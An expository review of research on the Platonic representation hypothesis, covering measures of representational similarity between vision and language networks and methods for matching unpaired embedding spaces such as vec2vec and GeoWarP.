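A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both networks. Unrelated networks would still score k/(n − 1) on average, because some neighbours would match by chance.

With ten neighbours, a score of 0.135 means that an item has 1.35 neighbours in common on average. Among 1,024 items, chance would produce about 0.1 shared neighbours. The agreement is almost 14 times the chance level, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ on average.

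Huh and colleagues compared language models of various sizes with several kinds of vision network, using ten neighbours and taking the best score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks. The scores reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues didn't know whether this showed poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks resembled one another more.

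### Comparing the whole geometry

Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are on each list of neighbours, whereas centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks.

The calculation starts by subtracting a network's average embedding from each of its embeddings, which centres the cloud of points on zero. It then takes the dot product of every item with every other item and with itself. This produces a table K for one network and a table L for the other, each with n rows and n columns. The score measures how well the tables match:

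CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over every entry.

Suppose one network represents a cat and a dog as −1, and a car and a van as 1. If a second network does the same, CKA is 1. If the second network uses −1 for the cat and the car and 1 for the dog and the van, separating the smaller of each kind from the larger, CKA is 0. If it uses two numbers per item, one for each distinction, CKA is about 0.71.

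Rotating a cloud of points or enlarging it evenly doesn't change CKA. Ignoring rotation is sensible because the direction of the axes is largely an accident of how training began. Stretching the cloud in one direction does change the score. Canonical correlation analysis ignores such stretching, which is why it can find a perfect match between wide tables of random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that ignores all reversible stretching can't distinguish between networks that use at least as many numbers per item as there are items.

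Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they switched after seeing the weak result, and a shared model of reality should involve more than short lists of neighbours.

### What happens among millions of items

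If a set of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures contained only a few cars, two networks would agree on a car's neighbours simply because the set had nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items but looking for their neighbours in much larger sets, including one of a million picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia and one of 15 million from the wider web. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision network that learned from pictures without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA.

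With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, or from an average of 1.35 shared neighbours to 0.08. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

Finding the same ten neighbours is harder among 15 million items, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still did fairly well, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The collapse is therefore specific to comparisons between vision and language. In a crowded set, a vision network and a language model might reasonably pick different neighbours. The picture closest to a photograph of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the caption closest to the photograph's own caption might name the same model of car.

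When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the set, the overlap stayed about the same. In a set of 15 million, that 1% is 150,000 items, so the overlap reflects agreement about broad regions, such as vehicles or buildings. They found a similar pattern when they compared text with video and with sound, though in smaller sets.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether language models still become more like vision networks as they improve. They tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. The newer models outperformed the older ones on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but their overlap with the vision network DINOv2 levelled off. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The old trend partly continued when they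 measured ability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They didn't improve the language and vision models together, so better vision networks might still raise the overlap, although it levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

Another problem is that the original test had only one caption per picture. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 12 generated pictures for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each picture. As they added more pictures per caption, the overlap fell, because a picture's nearest neighbours were increasingly other pictures made from the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours still had to be captions for other pictures. The overlap falls even if the networks don't change, and Koepke and colleagues treat this as a fault in the score. A low score on real data, where one picture has many possible captions, is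 therefore hard to interpret.

Short captions could also explain the poor match, since they omit so much. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement improved with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language was 83–92% of its value between two vision networks. For a stricter measure, which compares how two networks rank the distances between all pairs of items, the figure was only 51–58%.

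They conclude that vision and language networks share coarse structure but organise the details differently. However, when they ranked distances only among photographs of the same class, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language networks was still 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks. Some of the detail must therefore be shared too, at least when the captions describe the photographs thoroughly.

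### Scores that rise with network size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a different problem: larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

Part of the problem is width, meaning how many numbers each embedding contains. If two networks output pure noise for 1,024 items, their CKA will be about 0.5 when each embedding has 1,024 numbers and about 0.8 when each has 4,096. This happens because every item has a large dot product with itself in both tables, and in wide networks these entries outweigh the random entries for pairs of different items. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which weakens the effect. Neighbour overlap avoids it almost entirely, since its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

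Depth can also inflate the similarity scores between networks. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks to compare, so they often compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffling test. After each shuffle of the captions, they compare every pair of layers again and keep the best score. They then find a threshold t that only about 5% of these scores exceed. If s is the best score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

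max( (s − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. A perfect score remains 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 items as the original study. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the corresponding correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks also placed the same items close together, but at different distances.

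Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the geometry as a whole.

Koepke and colleagues dispute that this agreement is "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, the same share that gave stable agreement among 15 million items. In a set that sparse, an item's ten nearest neighbours may share little with it beyond a broad category. On their reading, the agreement that survived calibration is the same coarse agreement they found. Calibration can't resolve the dispute because it tests whether agreement exceeds chance, not how fine-grained it is.

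### Neighbours, order and distance

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these studies in *From Plato to Aristotle* by arguing that some use stronger tests than others. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other.

For example, suppose the distances from a dog to a wolf, a cat and a teapot are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another. The order is the same, so the dog has the same nearest neighbours in both, but the distances are not in proportion. Networks that agree about all distances also agree about their order, and networks that agree about order also agree about neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. Some pairs of tests can't be ranked this way, because networks can pass either one and fail the other. Together with their combinations, the tests form what mathematicians call a lattice.

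The original hypothesis belongs at the top of this lattice, because the networks in Huh and colleagues' proof agree on every distance. Their evidence from real networks is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom, so it could be correct and still leave most of the hypothesis unsupported.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement beyond the local level. The researchers connected all the items in each network with the set of links that has the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that appeared in both networks' trees. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would predict, and larger networks generally shared more. The researchers concluded that networks converge on global relationships too, though much less on distances. When they gave a shared link only 39% of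 full credit if its length differed by 10%, the trees' score fell to about 35% of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell almost as much.

But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language networks' trees, and a similar proportion of each full tree. The shared links therefore mostly show that the networks agree on nearest neighbours, and are weak evidence that they agree on global structure.

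Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to a change of scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large set than in a small one, so the test requires networks to agree on finer distinctions. In their own experiment, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 among 256 pictures to 0.0085 among 16,384. The overlap barely changed between language models that differed only in the random start of their training.

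This explanation is compatible with that of Koepke and colleagues, who also describe the larger sets as a finer test. The low scores still show a real difference in the details between vision and language networks, because two networks with identical geometry would score 1 at every scale.

Shi and colleagues' results conflict more seriously with those of Gröger and colleagues. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and calibrating the best score over all layers subtracts roughly the highest chance level. If that level rises faster with network size than the real score does, calibration can remove or even reverse a trend. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers or final layers instead of searching for the best pair,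 calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question.

Their results also make the surviving trend look less secure. The original study trimmed extreme values from the embeddings before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step and compared middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation for CKA also reversed. LLaMA had only three sizes to compare, too few for a reliable trend, but BLOOMZ had more, so its reversal on both measures is hard to dismiss.

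The best recent evidence for a closer match comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each word, the study finds the direction in a network's internal numbers that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. For an image classifier, it does the same with category names. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one network's directions to another's, including those for words not used in the fitting. Rotations preserve every distance, so this is a stricter kind of agreement than having the same neighbours. However, the study compares words and categories, such as "dog" and "teapot", so networks that match well at that level could still differ in which of a thousand dog photographs they represent as most alike.

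Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show what they had learned. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on correlations can't distinguish a genuine representation from a spurious one. For example, two networks might both group photographs of cows together because of the cows or because of the grass behind them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

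### Molecules, proteins and galaxies

Scientific data make it easier to check whether networks that agree are also right. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others take a string of characters that lists the atoms and their bonds, such as "CCO" for ethanol.

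Given the same small molecules, networks that read strings and networks that read atomic positions agreed more than vision and language networks had in the original study. General language models given the strings also agreed somewhat with both. The agreement between networks that read protein sequences and those that read protein structures was nearly twice as strong as the best result for small molecules. The strings specify which atoms are bonded, and the small molecules in this dataset were all close to their most stable shapes, so the positions added little information, which makes these results less surprising.

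Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models of materials that predicted energy more accurately had embeddings more like those of the best model. This fits the hypothesis, but some of the convergence may come from using the same training data rather than from shared physics. On familiar materials, networks of different designs trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than networks of the same design trained on different datasets.

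MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its embeddings were unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they point out that another strong model did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied test.

The most informative result came from structures unlike those in the training data. Edamadaka and colleagues gave large, complex molecules to models that had, in many cases, learned from materials such as crystals. The weaker models had each made different errors on familiar materials. Almost all the models performed poorly on the unfamiliar molecules, but their embeddings contained nearly the same information. The embeddings all lacked features needed to tell the molecules apart, and the information that remained depended mostly on the network's design.

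The result again depended on the choice of score. Measures of the whole geometry showed more agreement on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, while a score based on neighbours showed less. The high agreement on the whole geometry was a sign of shared failure. This is a problem for using agreement as evidence that networks have found something universal, because such evidence would be most valuable on unfamiliar data.

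In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on galaxies. They tested eleven families of models, with no extra training on astronomy, on telescope images and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. They then measured how well a simple calculation could recover physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass and rate of star formation, from the embeddings. Models that did better on these properties agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours, even when one model used images and the other used spectra. Agreement measured with CKA showed no such relationship. These results support the weaker hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues, and the link to physical properties makes it less likely that the models agree only because of some irrelevant feature of the data.

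All of this evidence for convergence comes from different kinds of data about the same thing, such as an image and a spectrum of one galaxy, a string and a set of coordinates for one molecule, or a photograph and its caption. Neighbour overlap and CKA also require paired items, so neither can be calculated for proteins and piano music. Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems trained to do many tasks well. They suggested that a system that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane might have little in common.

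## Matching two datasets with no paired examples

To connect proteins with piano music, a learner would have to work out which items correspond from the two clouds of embeddings alone. The clouds come from separately trained networks, so their axes are unrelated. They can also differ in their number of points and dimensions. The learner therefore has to rely on the pattern of distances inside each cloud.

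Distances can sometimes settle a match, but only if the shape has no symmetry. A triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10, shrunk by half, fits one with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in only one way, because each side has only one partner of the same length. If flipping is allowed, a triangle with exactly two equal sides fits a copy of itself in two ways, and an equilateral triangle fits a copy of itself in six.

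Even a unique fit doesn't show that the matched corners are related. One triangle might connect towns, while the other connects stars.

### Translating without a dictionary

Researchers first worked on this problem in translation. In the 1990s, according to *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020), they looked for translations by comparing which words tend to occur together in each language, using texts that were not translations of each other. Word embeddings later made the comparison easier. In 2013, according to Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever found that word embeddings from different languages have similar geometry. They used a small dictionary of known translations to fit a linear map from one language's embeddings to the other's.

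Later methods did without the dictionary. Some adjusted the map until a second network could no longer distinguish mapped words from real words of the other language. Others matched words whose similarities to the rest of the vocabulary were distributed in the same way in both languages. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction through Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) improved the final step, which had been to take the nearest word in the other language as the translation. It used the matched embeddings to build a rough translation system, translated a large amount of text with it, and extracted a dictionary from the result. This raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on average. But methods that started with some known translations still did better than those that started with none, as *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* notes.

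Dar points out that sentences are harder to match than words. Vocabularies are limited, and most words have a counterpart in the other language, but two large collections of sentences may have no sentences in common.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied a system called vec2vec to embeddings of whole texts. They were concerned about security, because someone who stole a database of embeddings, but not the network that produced them, might translate the embeddings into the space of a familiar network and then extract information about the original texts.

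Vec2vec learns to translate between the embeddings of two networks. It was trained on embeddings of a million texts from each network, with no text in both sets. One part of the system translates embeddings, and another learns to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings. The translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A
translator could do this and still scramble the meanings, so it is also trained to return the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to keep similar texts similar.

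Jha and colleagues tested 20 translations among five text networks. In 82% to 100% of cases, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one. Six of the 20 translations barely tested the method, because they were among three networks built on the same earlier network, BERT, and comparing those networks' embeddings without any translation already gave the right answer at least 99% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply on patient records, which are unlike the training texts, and was only 1% for one pair of networks.

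The vec2vec results were also the best of several attempts from different random starts, because this kind of training is unstable. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reran vec2vec and found that, averaged over the attempts, it did little or no better than chance for five of ten pairs of text networks.

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces vec2vec's competing networks with a single, nearly rigid rotation. It needs 60,000 texts instead of two million, and finishes in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Its accuracy on the same 20 translations was 96% to 100%. For text networks given the same kind of text, the match is therefore close to exact and fairly easy to find.

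### How GeoWarP works

GeoWarP, the method of Schnaus and colleagues, builds on mini-vec2vec and applies it to networks trained on different modalities. Suppose that it has to match photographs with captions. It first shifts each cloud so that its average is zero, then scales every embedding to length 1. With x for a photograph's embedding and y for a caption's, it looks for the smallest value of

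Σ Tᵢⱼ · ‖W·xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over every photograph i and caption j. The table T says which photographs go with which captions, and W is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The total is therefore small when every rotated photograph lands close to its partner. W cannot stretch or squash the cloud, which would make it too easy to force a fit between different shapes. If the captions have longer embeddings than the photographs, W places the photographs' space inside the larger one.

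Either unknown is easy to find if the other is known. If the partners are known, the solution to the Procrustes problem gives the best rotation W. Multiplying the coordinates of each x by those of its partner y and adding up the results gives a table of how the two sets of coordinates vary together. Any such table can be split into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. Dropping the stretch and combining the two rotations gives W. If W is known instead, a standard algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance between partners.

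At the start, neither the rotation nor the partners are known. GeoWarP could guess a rotation, assign partners, solve for the best rotation given those partners, and then repeat the last two steps. On a fixed set of items, neither of these steps can make the overall match worse, but the procedure can still settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

For example, suppose both clouds consist of the same four points, arranged as a kite with a long end and a short end, and the first guess at the rotation is off by half a turn. The long end of each kite then lies over the short end of the other, so the best assignment pairs long ends with short ends. The best rotation for that assignment is the same half turn, so nothing changes from then on, even though a perfect fit exists. Real clouds have hundreds of dimensions, and the method can get stuck in many more ways.

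Matching every photograph equally to every caption, to avoid starting from a guess, doesn't work either. Each photograph is then paired with the average caption, which is zero because of the initial shift, so the pairing gives no information about which way to rotate the data.

GeoWarP first solves a much smaller problem to get a starting point. It draws up to 10,000 items at random from each dataset and sorts each sample into 30 clusters of similar items. The clusters have no labels, but one might contain mostly street scenes and another mostly food. Each cluster's centre is the average of its items' embeddings.

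It then matches the 30 photograph centres to the 30 caption centres. If K and L are the two tables that CKA compares, here for the photograph centres and the caption centres, the reordering π of the caption centres with the highest CKA is the one that gives the largest value of

Σ Kᵢⱼ · L_π(i)π(j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of centres. The score is high if centres that are close together in one cloud have partners that are close together in the other. Finding the best reordering is closely related to the Gromov–Wasserstein problem, which matches two clouds by comparing distances within one to distances within the other, and so never needs common coordinates.

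There are more than 10³² ways to match 30 centres, too many to try, so Schnaus and colleagues use a search program. On a similar benchmark, it found the provably best answer for problems of up to 40 items. Matching thousands of individual photographs this way would be far harder. It would also rely on fine detail that Koepke and colleagues found vision and language networks mostly don't share.

GeoWarP repeats the clustering and matching 30 times on fresh samples and averages the results to reduce the effect of any one unusual sample. The average gives every photograph a score with every caption. GeoWarP uses these scores to assign provisional partners and calculate its first rotation. It then alternates 100 times between assigning partners and solving for the rotation.

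### How good the matches are

Schnaus and colleagues fit the rotation on photographs and captions with no known pairs, then test it on 40,504 photographs whose captions are known. For each photograph, they calculate the fraction of captions that are closer to it than its own caption is. This fraction averages 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one.

They tested all 21 pairings of seven vision networks and three language networks on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. GeoWarP's average error was 0.154, which is far better than chance, but for a typical photograph, about 6,200 wrong captions still ranked closer than the right one. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and vec2vec was generally close to 0.5. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006, which means about 24 wrong captions ranked closer than the right one.

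The photographs and captions in this test came from the same collection, although GeoWarP never saw a photograph together with its caption. In a harder version, the photographs came from MS COCO and the captions from Stanford Paragraph Captions, which describes each image in a whole paragraph. The average error rose to 0.236, mainly because one of the three language networks did badly on long descriptions. GeoWarP therefore doesn't need two halves of one dataset, but both collections cover the same sort of everyday scenes, so the result remains evidence of a shared source.

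A match this rough can still preserve some meaning. Schnaus and colleagues mapped photographs of ten kinds of object into the language network's space and labeled each photograph with the nearest category name. The labels were right 47% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

They also trained an image generator without any text, and used GeoWarP to turn captions into the image embeddings it takes as input. The pictures usually showed the right kind of scene but missed details. To score them automatically, another model looked at each picture and answered questions based on its caption. It answered 55% correctly, compared with 27% when the map was random and 82% for pictures from a generator trained on tens of millions of captioned images. The 55% came from using a language network whose training data included MS COCO captions. With one that hadn't been trained on them, the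 figure was 42%.

Much of this success depends on the starting point. For one vision network and one language network, matching methods that began with random partners had an error of 0.432, and those that began with equal partners had an error of 0.316. GeoWarP's clusters gave an error of 0.076 before any refinement, and the 100 rounds of refinement reduced it to 0.020. Repeating the clustering also helped, since a single round gave 0.148 instead of 0.076.

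Some of GeoWarP's best results were on biological data. One test matched two sets of measurements from 2,407 blood cells, one recording which genes were active and the other recording which stretches of DNA were open enough for the cell to read. GeoWarP's error was 0.089, compared with 0.121 for SCOT+, a method designed for this kind of data. Another test matched brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. GeoWarP's error was 0.033, about the same as a specialised method's 0.035.

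A few known pairs can improve the match considerably. GeoWarP uses them as fixed points when it matches the clusters, and gives them as much total weight as all its provisional pairs when it solves for the rotation. With up to 20 known pairs of photographs and captions, its error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. With 100 pairs, it was about three times lower. With 1,000, the simplest competing method, a rotation fitted only to the known pairs, had an error nearly as low as GeoWarP's. The competing methods needed at least 100 pairs to do as well as GeoWarP did with none.

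These comparisons used the same two networks that reached 0.020 without pairs, far below the average of 0.154. Networks that match less well may show a smaller advantage.

### When matching fails

When Schnaus and colleagues divided photographs and captions into clusters, the geometry of the cluster centres matched much more closely across the two datasets than the geometry of the items within any one cluster. The ten directions in which each dataset varied most accounted for most of the agreement. No matching method that relies on distances can recover details that the two datasets don't share.

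In some cases they share almost nothing. Schnaus and colleagues tried 14 combinations of data from seven scientific domains and compared GeoWarP's error with CKA, calculated from known pairs. CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in error (R² = 0.69). Eleven of the combinations were:

| Data to match | CKA | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from two text networks | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
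| Gene activity and open DNA in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and open DNA in four cell lines | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene activity in human and mouse cells | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tissue slides and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecular structures | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Tissue slides and CT scans | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Magnetic recordings of the brain and words | 0.01 | 0.50 |
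| Images and spectra of galaxies | 0.18 | 0.57 |

In each of the last four rows, the two datasets describe the same molecules, patients, words or galaxies, yet GeoWarP matched them no better than chance. A shared source is therefore not enough, and the two networks must also arrange what they have learned in a similar way. Some CKA values are rough because only 168 patients had both tissue slides and CT scans, and only 149 words had matching brain recordings.

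Similar geometry does not ensure a reliable match either. Gene activity and surface proteins had the highest CKA in the table, but the error varied widely from run to run. In the test with four cell lines, GeoWarP separated the lines correctly but matched two of them to each other's data. The same thing happens with a triangle that has two nearly equal sides, because the wrong fit is almost as good as the right one.

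GeoWarP can also miss a good match. Schnaus and colleagues used one speech network to embed recordings of two people reading the same sentences. The two sets of embeddings therefore already shared their axes, and each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other speaker's set was almost always the same sentence. GeoWarP does not use shared axes, and it had an error of 0.265.

Without any pairs, the biggest problem is knowing whether to trust the result. CKA is a good predictor of success, but calculating it requires pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say they can't yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

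A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. GeoWarP's error for galaxies hardly varied over five runs, yet it was consistently worse than chance. Something in the geometry of those two clouds repeatedly led it to the wrong match.

A few known pairs would make it much easier to check a match, even if GeoWarP never used them for matching. On ten held-back pairs, a random match would have an average error of 0.5, give or take about 0.09, so an error near 0.154 would be very unlikely by chance. But this check isn't possible for two datasets with no known connection, because they have no known pairs.

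### When theory guarantees a match

There is no proof that GeoWarP's answer is correct, but two groups have proved that shared factors can be recovered under stricter assumptions. Suppose that hospital records and fitness tracker readings come from different people in the same population. Both depend on two shared factors, age and fitness, and each also depends on private factors that don't affect the other. The aim is to recover the shared factors without knowing which records and readings belong together.

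Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023), in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning*, begin by separating each dataset into statistically independent sources of variation. They then pair up the sources whose distributions have the same shape. If one source has a long tail of high values in the hospital records, for example, they look for a source with the same tail in the tracker readings. With unlimited data, this is guaranteed to work if:

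- every measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden factors
- each factor leaves a distinct trace in every dataset it affects, so that no combination of other factors could produce the same trace
- every independent source has a distribution of a different shape, and none is symmetric.

If two sources had distributions of the same shape, the method couldn't tell which source in one dataset matched which in the other. Sturma and colleagues show that having different shapes is also necessary in most cases. Asymmetry matters because flipping a symmetric distribution leaves it unchanged. The method could still find a factor with such a distribution, but couldn't tell whether a high value in one dataset corresponded to a high or a low value in the other.

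With limited data, two different distributions can look the same by chance. Sturma and colleagues prove that the risk of such a false match falls exponentially with the number of datasets, since the coincidence would have to occur in each of them. A learner with data from dozens of fields would benefit from this, but only for factors that appear in all of them.

In *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024) relax some of these conditions. They look for weighted sums of each dataset's columns that have the same joint distribution in both. The private factors no longer have to be independent, but they must differ enough between the datasets that no sum containing them has the same distribution in both.

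That condition ensures the method isolates the shared factors, but the two versions could still be rotated relative to each other. If the factors follow bell curves and form a perfectly round cloud, every rotation looks the same. Timilsina and colleagues rule this out by assuming, for example, that the factors are independent, that none has a bell-curve or otherwise symmetric distribution, and that no factor's distribution is a rescaled copy of another's.

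Known pairs can replace the assumptions about shape. Timilsina and colleagues prove that having as many pairs as shared factors is enough. Canonical correlation analysis, which uses only paired data, would need at least as many pairs as shared and private factors combined.

In some applications to real data, they found that the version without pairs "often struggles to produce sensible results". They suspect the data broke their assumptions. In a test on lung cancer cells, the version without pairs was about three times as accurate as an earlier method that used at least 256 pairs. With a single pair added, it was about five times as accurate as the earlier method.

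Both results assume that measurements are weighted sums of the factors, which is often untrue of raw images or text. Embeddings produced by networks may fit this assumption better, but nobody can directly check the conditions on the hidden factors.

A more basic problem for a search across unrelated fields is that Sturma and colleagues' method treats two sources with the same distribution as the same factor. The gaps between radioactive decays and the gaps between calls to a call centre both roughly follow an exponential distribution, so after rescaling they have the same shape, and the method would report a shared factor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that different factors never have the same distribution. But in such a search, the learner needs to find out whether two similar-looking factors are really the same.

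### What would happen with unrelated datasets?

GeoWarP has no way to report that two datasets don't correspond, so it would match even proteins with piano music. If each were grouped into 30 clusters, some pairing of the clusters would always score highest, and the assignment step would then give each item a partner until one side ran out. Schnaus and colleagues didn't test GeoWarP on unrelated datasets, and their error measure wouldn't apply there because the items have no true partners.

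If the two clouds had little geometry in common, the match would probably change from run to run. The match might be stable if both had, say, one dense region and a few remote groups. GeoWarP might then match the most common kinds of protein with the most common kinds of musical phrase, which would be a real but fairly useless similarity between the datasets.

The usual shuffling test wouldn't detect this, because it starts from a known order. GeoWarP searches for the best order itself, so scrambling the rows beforehand makes no systematic difference.

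A better test would compare the real match with matches to artificial clouds that have the same spread as the real data in every direction but no other structure. Each search should be equally thorough, since the best of 10³² arrangements will look fairly good even for noise. If proteins fitted piano music much better than they fitted the artificial clouds, the two would share some geometry beyond their overall spread, though they might still be unrelated, like the towns and the stars.

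Matching unrelated things could still be useful if they had a similar structure. Suppose one network has learned from recordings of springs and another from recordings of electrical circuits, and both arrange their recordings by how quickly the motion or current dies away. Matching the two arrangements might pair heavily damped springs with heavily damped circuits. A researcher could then hide the later part of some circuit recordings and predict it from the matched springs, after adjusting for units. If these predictions were better than predictions from randomly chosen springs, the match would be useful, even though no spring is the true partner of any circuit. The same test would work for proteins and piano music only if someone could specify what a piece of music should predict about a protein.

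## Training one network on several domains

Another approach avoids matching by training a single network on both datasets. For example, photographs and captions still come in separate batches, with no labels showing which belong together, but the same weights have to work for both.

### How shared weights help and interfere

Each domain usually gets its own input layer, which converts its data into lists of numbers of a common length, and its own output layer, which makes the predictions. The domains share the layers in between. After a batch from domain B, the training program adjusts the shared weights in the direction that lowers B's error. This also changes the error on domain A, by roughly

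−η · (g_A · g_B)

where η is the size of the step, and g_A and g_B list how quickly each domain's error rises as each shared weight increases. If the two lists mostly agree, their dot product is positive and A's error falls, even though the batch contained nothing from A. If they mostly disagree, A's error rises, which researchers call interference. If the two domains depend on different weights, the product is zero and training on B leaves A alone.

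Training on one domain can improve performance on another at first and worsen it later. Suppose domains A and B share a single weight w, and A's error is (w − 2)² while B's is (w − 3)². If w starts at 0, training on B reduces A's error until w reaches 2, then increases it. Training on both equally brings w to 2.5, which leaves a small error on each.

A compromise like this can still be worthwhile if A has little data. Suppose B has enough data to fix its weight at 3, while A has only noisy readings of its own weight, each with a noise variance of 1. With one reading, A's own estimate has an average squared error of 1, and averaging it with B's 3 reduces the error to 0.5. With ten readings, A's own error is already down to 0.1, and averaging with B's 3 raises it to 0.275.

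A larger network has more room to keep separate mechanisms for separate domains, so negative transfer is a particular risk for small networks. The order of training also matters. If the network trains on A and then only on B, nothing keeps w near 2, so it drifts to 3. Mixing batches from A and B keeps pulling w back toward 2.

### How information adds up without pairs

In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) worked out, for an idealised case, when a second dataset should help. As in Sturma and colleagues' method, every reading is a weighted sum of shared and private factors, but here with random noise added.

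The simplest example has a single shared factor θ. In the first domain, each reading equals θ plus noise with a variance of 1. The information that n readings carry about θ is

n · a² / σ²

where a is how strongly a reading responds to θ and σ² is the noise variance. Statisticians call this the Fisher information, and the best estimate of θ has a variance of one divided by it. Ten readings carry 10 units of information, so the variance is 0.1.

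Now add ten readings from a second domain that responds twice as strongly, so that each equals 2θ plus noise with the same variance. They carry 10 · 2² = 40 units. The noise in the two datasets is independent, so the information adds up to 50 and the variance falls to 0.02. With Σx and Σy for the two sums of readings, the combined estimate is

(Σx + 2·Σy) / 50

The readings in the two datasets are not paired. Ten more readings from the first domain would have reduced the variance only to 0.05, so the second domain's data are more useful here, even to someone who cares only about the first.

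A second domain can also supply information that the first one lacks. If every reading in the first domain measures the sum of two factors, no number of those readings can separate the factors, but adding readings of just one factor from another domain would. Gupta and colleagues prove general versions of both results for any number of factors.

This theory uses "unpaired" in a narrow sense. The readings are not matched in pairs, but they all measure the same fixed factors. This is more like measuring one object with two instruments than collecting photographs and texts about thousands of different things.

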